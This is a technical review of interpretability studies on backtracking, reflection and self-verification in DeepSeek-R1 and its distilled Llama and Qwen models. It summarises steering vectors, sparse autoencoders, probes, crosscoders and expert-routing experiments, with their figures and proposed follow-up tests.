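In July 2025, Ward and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first study, asked where the backtracking direction comes from. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. They then ran the same text through the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, computed a steering vector from each, and tried both vectors in both models.

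Steering with the base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as steering with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model's activations already contain a direction that can trigger backtracking, but it has this effect only after the model is fine-tuned.

Ward and colleagues also changed where they took the activations from. In the first study, the vector came partly from the backtracking passage itself and could have represented little more than the word "Wait". They got their best results at layer 10 with activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, when the model had not yet written "Wait". They also multiplied the vector by the matrix that converts activations into next-token scores, and found that the base model's vector did not noticeably raise the scores for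 "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did raise them, but these were worse at steering.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space almost never have a similarity above 0.1, so the vectors are clearly related. The team conclude that both capture the same representation. Some similarity was likely anyway, since one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both processed the same text.

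### Controls and the effect of noise

To check that other disturbances would not do the same, Ward and colleagues compared the base model's vector with five alternatives:

- the average activation over all the text
- random Gaussian noise
- the current activation added to itself, which makes it longer without turning it
- a vector computed from sentences of ordinary deduction
- a vector computed from sentences that set up the problem

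The backtracking vector raised the share of "Wait" far more than any of these. But random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" noticeably more often, and its text stayed coherent. The team don't explain why. Noise may cause small mistakes that the model then corrects, or the model may have learned to write "Wait" whenever its activations are unusual.

Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the extra "Wait"s follow actual mistakes. Repeating the experiment on R1 would be one of the more useful comparisons with the distilled Llama, because it would help show whether the two models share a computation. If noise made R1 write "Wait" mainly after mistakes, but made the distilled Llama write it whether or not it had made a mistake, the two models would probably be detecting different things.

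The measure of backtracking also becomes less reliable as steering gets stronger. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting how many of the model's words were "wait" or "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences picked out by these keywords were backtracking. This fell to 48% at the strongest setting in this check, so some of the additional "Wait"s may not have been followed by real backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the keyword sentences to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had classified some of these as uncertainty.

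### What "repurposed" means

Ward and colleagues call the direction "repurposed", meaning that fine-tuning gave an existing signal a new effect. When the base model processes a solution, its activations tend to differ shortly before the points where the distilled model backtracked. The base model uses this information in some way, but its later layers don't produce "Wait" in response to it. Fine-tuning on R1's samples changed the weights so that the later layers produce it.

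What the signal represents is unknown. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they tested whether it represents something abstract, such as uncertainty, but got no clear result. They call the finding an existence proof that base models contain some representation that reasoning training can build on.

The direction also failed as a detector. The team found it active throughout the text and only loosely connected to backtracking, whereas an internal switch for backtracking should be active just before the model backtracks and rarely at other times. The model sometimes backtracked without the direction being present, and sometimes carried on when it was. Changing the model's behavior also took a moderately strong push along the direction. They suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence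 Directions in Reasoning Models* similarly cautions that a direction which can change backtracking may not be one the model normally relies on to that extent.

This result is one of the most informative findings about a distilled model, but it is hard to extend to R1 because the signal came from Llama's pretraining. If R1's training repurposed anything, it was already in V3-Base. The result might not even hold for the distilled models built on Qwen.

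The equivalent experiment on R1 is possible in principle because R1 and V3-Base have the same architecture. Researchers would run R1's reasoning through V3-Base, compute a vector from the activations on the tokens before each backtrack, and add it to both models. The difference between the base and reasoning models might be smaller than in Llama, because V3-Base saw reasoning text in pretraining and might also backtrack when steered. In that case, R1's later training would have strengthened an existing link. If the vector caused backtracking only in R1, that would show that training had repurposed a base-model signal in both families, though not necessarily the same signal.

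### Features that raise and lower "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same two Llama models without choosing a direction in advance. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features at layer 15. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature can matter in both models, only in the base model or only in the distilled one.

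The team used the same gradient approximation as in attribution patching to estimate how much each feature affected the probability of "wait" as the next word. They kept the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many features in both groups were shared by the two models, which fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on what the base model already has. None of the features that raised the probability of "wait" belonged to the base model alone.

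They then steered the model with each feature on one problem, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Steering strongly with features that promote "wait" often produced only "WaitWait" repeated. Features that suppress it had more varied effects. One sent the model back to its original approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and others made it stop reasoning and answer.

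A larger test used 100 problems from MATH-500, of which the unsteered model had solved 81. The team steered the first 100 tokens with one feature at a time. With three features that make "wait" less likely, accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. With one that makes it more likely, accuracy fell to 61%. All four made the solutions longer, by 21% to 45% at the median. Suppressing "wait" at the start did not shorten the reasoning, so counting the word is a poor measure of how much a model reconsiders.

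This study mainly concerns the computation behind backtracking, but covers only the last step before the backtracking word appears. A comparable study of the full model would need a crosscoder trained on V3-Base and R1. Researchers could then check whether R1 also has features that restart an approach or end the reasoning, and whether V3-Base shares them.

### Turning reflection up and down

Later studies often steer reflection, in which the model re-examines earlier steps. Reflection overlaps with self-verification, and researchers identify both by many of the same words. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, published in December 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained a small SAE on activations from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, taking one from the end of each reasoning step across 500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the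 team averaged the SAE directions most specific to reflection into one vector.

They steered by scaling the component of the activation that lies along this vector. Removing that component is ablation, which turned the toy activation (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) earlier. Adding it a second time gives (3.2, 2.6). Unlike ordinary steering, this method has no effect when the activation has no component along the vector.

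The table gives the average number of reflection steps per problem on AIME 2025.

| Change to the reflection component | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| Subtract it 1.5 times | 58.6 |
| Remove it | 73.6 |
| None | 90.5 |
| Add it once more | 131.0 |
| Add it 1.5 times more | 166.9 |

The effect is orderly, and vectors learned on mathematics also worked on other subjects. On GPQA, the corresponding backtracking vector raised the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3, or lowered it to 6.5. But removing the reflection component on AIME eliminated less than a fifth of the reflection, so most of it does not depend on this single direction at this location.

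Zhang and colleagues changed the output of the last layer at the end of each reasoning step, when the model only has to choose the next token. The intervention can therefore affect only how the next step begins. Once a step begins with "Wait", the model tends to continue with a check. The result is evidence of this writing habit, but only limited evidence of how the model determines that a check is needed.

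R1 probably backtracks too, since the distilled models were trained on text it generated. Researchers could test this using only R1's text, by forcing or forbidding "Wait" at the start of a step and counting how often R1 then checks its work.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for directions that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these directions reduced reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The test is too small to show whether the lost reflection was useful.

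### How much of the reflection is needed

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on much larger sets of problems. They computed a reflection direction from the first token of steps containing words such as "wait" and "double-check", and steered only at the start of each step. They tested two distilled models and the RL-trained QwQ-32B. These are their results on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, averaged over ten runs, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

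| Model | Tokens, less reflection | Accuracy, less reflection | Tokens, more reflection | Accuracy, more reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 | +124.2% | +0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 | +184.7% | −0.31 |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 | +51.6% | −0.06 |

Most of the reflection contributed little on these easy problems. Steering affected the distilled models more than QwQ-32B, especially when used to increase reflection, although QwQ is larger and differs from them in other ways.

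Within the distilled Qwen family, suppressing reflection lowered accuracy less in larger models, by 1.57 points at 1.5B, 0.89 at 7B and 0.08 at 14B. This trend is weak evidence that R1, with 671 billion parameters, could drop most of its reflection without losing accuracy. The loss also depends on the difficulty of the problems. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the 14B model lost 2.2 points under the same steering, while QwQ-32B lost only 0.3. Because the claim concerns R1's behavior, a first test needs only its outputs. The test would suppress the reflection words while R1 writes and measure its accuracy on problems that are hard for it.

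### Unstable "Wait"s and further RL

Most of these vectors depend on finding the places where a model reflects, usually by searching for keywords. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) checked 541 such places in text generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They cut the text just before each one and had the model continue ten times. At 54% of the places, the model didn't reflect or change approach in any of the ten continuations. At only 36 (6.7%) did it do so in at least eight.

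Many of this model's "Wait"s are therefore close to chance events. Yan and colleagues found that replacing their keyword labels with a language model's labels made little difference to steering. The two results are compatible, since both kinds of label record what the model wrote in one sample rather than how likely it was to write it.

Zhuang and colleagues built a vector from the 36 stable places, removed some information about the question's subject from it, and used it to suppress reflection. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for a vector from all 541 places. Part of this gain probably came from more answers finishing before the 4,096-token cutoff. With a cutoff of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model scored only 18.2%. The comparison between the vectors is more informative. At the 1,024-token cutoff, vectors from 36 randomly chosen places did no better than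 the one from all 541, while the vector from the stable places added 7 points.

The resampling test would work on R1 without access to its activations. If R1's final RL stage taught it to write "Wait" for a reason, its "Wait"s should recur more often than the student's when it is resampled from the same point. If they recur about as often as the student's, that would be evidence that the distilled models inherited this habit from R1.

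The same study provides indirect evidence that a steering direction can remain usable after RL, at least in two small models. Zhuang and colleagues added their vector, unchanged, to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other developers had trained further with RL. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.6% in the first and from 72.6% to 81.2% in the second, and both models used far fewer reflection words.

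R1's final RL stage also followed fine-tuning, so it may not have erased a direction that the fine-tuning created. The closest test would be to compute a steering vector in Dev3, the checkpoint from just before that stage, and add it to R1, but researchers would need Dev3's weights as well as R1's.

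## Probes and sparse features for self-verification in the distilled models

The steering experiments changed how often a distilled model writes "Wait", but they could not show whether the model checks anything when it writes the word. This matters when a distilled model is used in place of R1, because fine-tuning on R1's text could have taught it to write as if it were checking its work without teaching it to check.

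Researchers have looked for the difference in the distilled models' activations, which do contain information about whether an answer is right. But many features that appear to represent reasoning respond to particular words, and the most detailed account of how a distilled model produces "Wait" contains no evidence that the model is checking its work.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five distilled R1 models (the 1.5B, 7B and 32B Qwens and the 8B and 70B Llamas) and on QwQ-32B. The models solved problems from three mathematics datasets and KnowLogic, a logic dataset. A long solution often proposes an answer several times, so the team split each solution where words such as "wait" or "double-check" began a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and marked it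 right or wrong. The probes learned to predict that mark from the reasoning model's last-layer activation at the end of the piece. Many of the selected probes were linear.

The team measured how well the probes ranked answers with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also measured calibration, meaning whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gaps:

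ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − mean score|

Suppose 60 answers have a mean score of 0.9 and 85% of them are right, while 40 have a mean score of 0.3 and 40% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Most of the probes had an AUC above 0.7 and a calibration error of 0.10 or less. They generally worked better in larger models, which is mildly encouraging for R1. The probe for the distilled 32B Qwen had an AUC above 0.9 on AIME, but that result comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems. The table shows how well probes for the distilled 8B Llama carried over from one set of problems to another.

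| Probe trained on | AUC on GSM8K | AUC on MATH | AUC on AIME | AUC on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets but poorly from mathematics to logic. On AIME, probes trained on other sets still ranked answers fairly well, but their calibration errors rose to between 0.25 and 0.31. If the model has a general signal that an answer is correct, these probes captured only part of it.

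Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the distilled Llama early on MATH. Stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but does not use this information efficiently, since it keeps checking answers that the probe rates as almost certainly right.

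One would expect a distilled model that copied R1's habit of rechecking to recheck too much. But R1 may do this too, because the accuracy reward in its RL depended on the final answer and not on how soon the model stopped.

The team also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. It did much worse on MATH than the probe for the distilled Llama, even when both predicted only final answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on long reasoning strengthened the signal. However, each model processed its own solutions, and a long solution full of rechecks gives a probe more information than a short one. A cleaner comparison would run both models on the same text, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking.

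### How much of the signal is in the wording

The text of a solution that is going wrong often shows signs of it, such as greater length or more hesitant wording. A probe could detect these signs even if the model has not judged the answer, so researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a text-based classifier in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The probe predicted whether a solution's final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 in both models. The classifier, which used eleven features of the text, including how often the model wrote verifying or backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the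 activations contained information that the text features did not. But the probe's lead was below 0.05, the minimum the team had set in advance for crediting the activations.

The probe also missed many of the errors that self-verification ought to catch. The team restarted failed solutions from many points to see where they could still have succeeded. In some, the model could recover until a particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. The probe for the 8B model gave 81% of these solutions at least a 50% chance of being correct. None of the individual probes they tested located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length.

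Neither model is a distilled R1 model, so the exact figures don't apply to the distilled models. But they do show that an AUC of around 0.8, which is typical for the distilled Llama on mathematics, could come largely from the style of the text.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a probe for logical validity reached an AUC of 0.964 on trials where the model's own answers were no better than chance. When the researchers removed the premises or replaced them with premises from another problem, much of the signal remained, because valid and invalid conclusions differed in how plausible they looked by themselves. Part of the signal did depend on the premises. An equivalent control would help in a distilled R1 model. It would keep the proposed answer and replace the working that led to it. If the probe's score barely changed, the probe would be measuring how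 the answer looks.

### Predicting how long the model will reason

Some of a model's checking may depend more on the question than on any mistake. Sheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict reasoning length from the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning section. The predictions had correlations above 0.8 with the actual number of reasoning tokens.

At that point there is no answer to check, so the prediction must come from the question. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for the easiest MATH problems from the mean for each of the four harder levels. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. Adding the average of these vectors during generation lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning. Much of the effect came through the token that ends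 the reasoning, which became less likely when they added the average vector and more likely when they subtracted it.

A distilled model may keep checking a correct answer partly because the question looked hard. The probes don't show that the model plans how many checks to make, since an estimate of difficulty would also predict the length of the reasoning.

Repeating this experiment on R1 would take less compute and storage than many other white-box experiments. Researchers would need R1's answer lengths, which they can get from its outputs, and one pass over each question to collect the activations. They would not have to store activations for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

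### Features selected by reasoning words

A probe finds only the property that researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder offers a list of features to search, but researchers still have to decide which ones concern reasoning. Galichin and colleagues did this with the ten words that R1 used much more often than reference solutions did. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the distilled 8B Llama and gave each feature a "ReasonScore":

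ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. If a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere, its score is 0.003 when H is 1 and −0.001 when H is 0.

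The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified individual features while the model solved problems. These are some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four answers.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME tokens | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
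| None | 53.3 | 12,400 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7 | 14,700 | 95.4 | 52.0 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14,100 | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0 | 12,800 | 94.2 | 53.0 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 | 12,000 | 95.0 | 53.0 |

The gains are suggestive but small. The largest improvement on AIME is four of 30 problems. The team also chose most of these features for their top MATH-500 results in an earlier round, which makes the MATH-500 gains look larger than they would on new problems. The feature with the largest AIME gain made the reasoning slightly shorter, so its benefit did not come from extra checking.

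The ReasonScore is high for features that are active around certain words, whatever the model is doing there. Hand inspection and steering have to establish what the features represent, but the results of both could also be due to the words alone. A person who reads passages full of "Wait" and "perhaps" will see uncertainty in them. Steering that makes the model write "Wait" may also lead it to write the check that usually follows, even if the feature only represents the word.

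### Do the features track reasoning or its vocabulary?

In January 2026 a group at Berkeley and UCSF put this doubt to the test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first give a reason to expect SAEs to favor words. Suppose that activations during reasoning have one constant part, such as a response to "wait", and another part that varies with the content and is spread over many directions. The penalty that keeps features sparse shrinks each coefficient c toward zero by the same amount. In an idealized SAE the size that remains is

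max(|c| − λ/2, 0)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Let the constant part have a coefficient of 1, and let the varying part consist of 100 coefficients of 0.1. The two parts are equally long as vectors. With λ = 0.4, the constant part keeps a coefficient of 0.8 and all 100 others become zero. The dictionary then has a feature for the word and none for the reasoning around it.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. One of the models was the distilled 8B Llama, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. For each combination, the team took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into the web text and measured how much the feature's activation rose. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

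| Response to inserted words in R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Features, mathematics text | Features, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) | 46 | 25 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 14 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 19 | 20 |
| None to speak of | 23 | 41 |

Gemini 3 Pro then examined up to 20 of the unresponsive features in each combination. For each feature, it proposed a pattern that might activate it, wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the pattern, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. The team ran the texts through the model and let Gemini revise the proposed pattern up to ten times. Of the 248 features examined, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

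This is strong evidence against naming a feature after the passages where it is active. It does not directly refute the interpretation of the 46 features, because Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose their own 100 candidates from it. Their standard is also strict. A feature that responds to both "wait" and real doubt would fail, and a ten-round search might find counterexamples for features of many other concepts. The distilled Llama was also the least clear case on mathematics text, where Gemini gave a superficial explanation with high confidence for only 14 of 20 features. Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case tests of single features would miss it.

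Galichin and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, do not seem to have replied directly to the critique. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites it, proposes training SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens. That could reduce the dependence on individual words, although a chunk can also have a recognizable style.

A feature that mainly detects "Wait" in a distilled model probably has a counterpart in R1, since R1 also writes the word, but finding that counterpart would reveal little about how R1 checks its work. The critique also applies to SAEs trained on the full R1, so researchers would have to run the insertion test on those too.

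### Features that the base model lacks

If fine-tuning taught a distilled model to check its work, some of the relevant features might be missing from its base model. Baek and Tegmark looked for such features by comparing the 1.5B, 7B and 14B distilled Qwens with their base models, using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models. Most features were shared, but those specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, often active near "wait", and one for verifying a computation, such as working through a test case for a program.

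Removing reasoning features that were stronger in the distilled model made words like "Wait" and "Therefore" less likely in that model but had little effect in the base model. This difference is partly due to feature selection, because the team chose features that mattered less to the base model. In one example, the unsteered model was asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3 and answered 6 in 289 words. With a self-reflection feature amplified, the model took 970 words, invented multiple-choice options, rechecked its answer repeatedly and settled on the option for 4.

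Baek and Tegmark think similar-looking features in the base model represent only the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself. The distilled model's features may also represent only the word, since making "wait" more likely could by itself increase rechecking.

Troitskii and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study of the distilled Llama, which they call "R1" (explained in a footnote). Their best guess is that the features that most promote "wait" contribute to producing the word itself, and they could not tell whether those features trigger any particular kind of reasoning. Some features that suppress "wait" were active at final answers or at the end of the reasoning, so they may have more to do with when the model finishes.

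Galichin and colleagues also compared the distilled Llama with its base. They trained an SAE on the base model and then fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning text, on the distilled model's activations, or on both. Of their 46 features, 4% appeared with the reasoning text alone, none with the distilled model alone, and 51% to 60% with both, depending on which was introduced first. They conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning training.

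This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding of a usable backtracking direction in the same base model, but an SAE can miss a direction that is present in the activations. Even with the right model and the right text, this procedure failed to recover at least 40% of the features, so a feature's absence from the base model's dictionary is weak evidence that the base model lacks it.

### Tracing a "Wait" back through the model

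Hu and colleagues took a more direct approach in the distilled 7B Qwen and asked what causes a particular "Wait". Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. They trained a small sparse network T, a "transcoder adapter", to reproduce what fine-tuning had changed in each MLP:

MLP of the distilled model ≈ MLP of the base model + T

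The adapters had 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers. A model with the base MLPs plus the adapters wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Without the adapters, a hybrid with the distilled model's attention and the base model's MLPs hardly reasoned, so the changes in the MLPs are essential to reasoning. A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of the features as specific to reasoning. Most of the others concerned general language or technical subjects.

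The team then examined a problem from AIME 2025. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly derived the answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The team estimated how much each earlier token and adapter feature contributed to that prediction. Features that directly promote words like "Wait" contributed most. Those features drew on the base model's representations and on features active only at the formatting tokens around the prompt. The "70" contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature appeared to verify the answer or express uncertainty.

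To test this explanation, Hu and colleagues collected all 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and all 811 that respond to the prompt's formatting, which together make up about 2.4% of the adapter features. The table shows how often the model wrote "wait" after they removed these groups or added them to the hybrid.

| Version of the model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Base MLPs with the full adapters | 5.5 |
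| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half, without reducing accuracy on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond or the AMC23 competition set. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the lost text may have been useful there. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

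This result supports, more strongly than any other on distilled models, the idea that they learned the wording of self-verification without learning to check their answers. The formatting tokens are the same in every conversation, so features that respond only to them cannot carry information about whether a particular answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that information in the same 7B model, but the "Wait" that Hu and colleagues traced showed little sign of depending on it.

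This evidence is not conclusive, though, because the answer 70 was correct, so there was no error to detect. The team found similar patterns in the middle of reasoning and after a typo in the prompt, but the crucial cases are those where "Wait" follows a real mistake. The adapters also leave changes in attention unexplained, and the signals that the hesitation features receive from the base model could include some form of doubt.

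Cheng and colleagues found another sign that a model can use the language of checking without doing much checking. They suppressed three of the most active SAE features in the same 7B model while it reasoned, and its mathematical formatting got worse each time. Suppressing one of them also made the model write longer, more repetitive text with more phrases about its own thinking. Disturbing the model increased the language of checking, as it did when random noise made the distilled Llama write "Wait" more often, but such repetitive text is unlikely to contain much real checking.

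None of these experiments shows whether "Wait" is tied more closely to errors in R1 than in the distilled models. Researchers could test this from outputs alone by giving R1 and a distilled model the same partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted error that the wording doesn't reveal. They would then count how often each model writes "Wait" next. If the errors changed that count a lot in R1 but little in the distilled model, the account of hesitation based on the 7B Qwen would not hold for R1.

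## Experiments inside the full 671-billion-parameter model

In 2025 at least six teams read or changed the internal activity of the full R1. Two found features that they link to backtracking or noticing an error. Several teams have steered the distilled models toward or away from backtracking and measured the result, but apparently nobody has published such a test on the full R1. Most of the published interventions on the full R1 act on its experts, which the distilled models lack.

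### Two sparse autoencoders at layer 37

In April 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire released the first public SAEs for R1. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from its own reasoning dataset and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large dataset of mathematical reasoning, according to *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. The file names on Goodfire's download page indicate that both SAEs are for layer 37 of 61. By coincidence, this is about the same relative depth at which Venhoff and colleagues steered two distilled Qwen models.

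Goodfire lists backtracking among the behaviors the features capture. It doesn't report steering R1 with a backtracking feature, or how often such a feature is active when R1 is not backtracking. Nobody seems to have run Ma and colleagues' insertion test on the R1 features to see whether they merely respond to certain words.

Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most, which allow a partial check without running R1. If nearly all the top passages for a backtracking feature contained "Wait", the feature would probably be detecting the word rather than a change of approach. This check should use the current files, because Goodfire first uploaded a wrong version of one SAE and replaced it on 17 April.

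### When steering R1 works

Goodfire gives two examples of steering R1 with a single feature. Amplifying a division feature on the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?" changed the operation from multiplication to division. Amplifying an "Answer Quickly" feature on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" shortened R1's thinking. Both interventions worked at only some of the strengths tried. Goodfire calls the work early and says it has not systematically investigated how often the two effects described below occur or what causes them.

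The first effect is that steering worked only after R1 had begun its reasoning with an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed at the start of R1's reasoning. Near the end of the opening, the team also found attention sinks, which are tokens with far stronger activations than normal. These usually appear at the beginning of a response.

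Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training text that the model treats them as part of the prompt. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". The features active during the opening also resembled those active in the prompt more than those in the later reasoning. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it with little compute in the distilled models, which learned from text with similar openings. If steering those models also fails until the opening ends, the effect comes from the shared text and not from R1's size or its RL.

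The second effect appears when the steering is too strong. In most models, amplifying a feature for dogs makes the output more and more about dogs until it becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behavior and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly recognizes that its activations are disturbed and corrects for this, much as it backtracks when an approach fails. On this view, its training may have rewarded some awareness of its own internal state.

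When Ward and colleagues added random noise to the distilled Llama's activations, it wrote "Wait" more often, which may be a related effect. If the two effects have the same cause, they don't require RL on the model itself, because the distilled Llama had none.

A simpler possible explanation for R1's return to normal is that later layers respond to a feature only within the range of strengths that occurred in training. In that case, R1 would be unaffected by strong steering rather than detecting it. If the text R1 writes under strong steering contained more "Wait"s and abandoned starts than usual, that would favor self-correction, but Goodfire doesn't report such a count.

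### Routing by word meaning

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues at Intel (2025) studied how R1 assigns tokens to experts. In each layer that has experts, one shared expert processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token. Earlier studies of mixture-of-experts models had found that routing depends mostly on the token itself. The team asked whether R1's routing also depends on what a word means.

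They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank", which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked the model to define the word in its context and counted how many experts the two sentences had in common. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected for chance:

score = (shared experts − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

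Two random sets of 8 experts chosen from 256 share an average of 0.25 experts (8 × 8 / 256). If R1 uses 4 of the same experts for both sentences, the score is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.48.

In R1 and both Mixtral models tested for comparison, the overlap was higher for words with the same meaning. The difference grew with model size and was larger in the middle layers. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether R1's result comes from its training or from having many more experts to choose from. Running V3-Base on the same sentences would help, since it has the same experts but none of R1's later training.

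### Features for "Wait" and for errors at layer 7

The same team then looked for routing patterns in R1's reasoning. They had R1 take 100 steps in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated laboratory where it had to tune quantum crystals to start a reactor. They noticed backtracking and self-evaluation in its reasoning. They collected 200,000 activations from layer 7, just before the router, and trained an SAE with 28,672 features on them.

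One feature was active when R1 caught an error in its own reasoning. In one example, R1 wonders whether a crystal inside the reactor is accessible, then writes "Wait" and notes that the list of accessible objects includes it. Another feature was the most active on the word "Wait". It also responded to "bet", "probably", "fail" and "attempt", and the team interprets this pattern as uncertainty about the current strategy. But the ten tokens the team lists for this feature also include "notes", "output" and "3", and it responded more than twice as strongly to "bet" as to "Wait".

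The SAE was trained on only about seven activations per feature, all from one task, and its 30,000 training steps of 4,096 activations each went through them about 600 times. Some of its features may therefore be specific to this reactor. Goodfire's SAEs, trained on much broader material, are a better starting point for studying backtracking.

Olson and colleagues also found that the tokens activating the "Wait" feature tended to go to the same experts. Two experts were each among the five most often chosen for eight of the ten tokens. The team concludes that experts specialize in thought processes. However, the SAE reads the same activations as the router, so tokens that share a strong feature are likely to share experts whatever the feature represents. Several of the experts often chosen for "Wait" were also common for "reactor" and "microscope". The team changed nothing inside the model,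 so the study doesn't show that these experts cause R1 to check or reconsider anything.

### Amplifying two experts

In May 2025 a team mostly from Tencent did intervene. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, searched for "cognitive experts" by measuring how closely each expert's activity is tied to certain tokens. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information, or nPMI. For a token x and an expert y:

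nPMI(x, y) = log₂[p(y given x) / p(y)] / −log₂ p(x, y)

Here p(y) is the share of all tokens that the router sends to the expert, p(y given x) is the share of occurrences of x that it sends there, and p(x, y) is the share of all tokens that are x and go to that expert. The value is 1 if x and the expert only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they never occur together.

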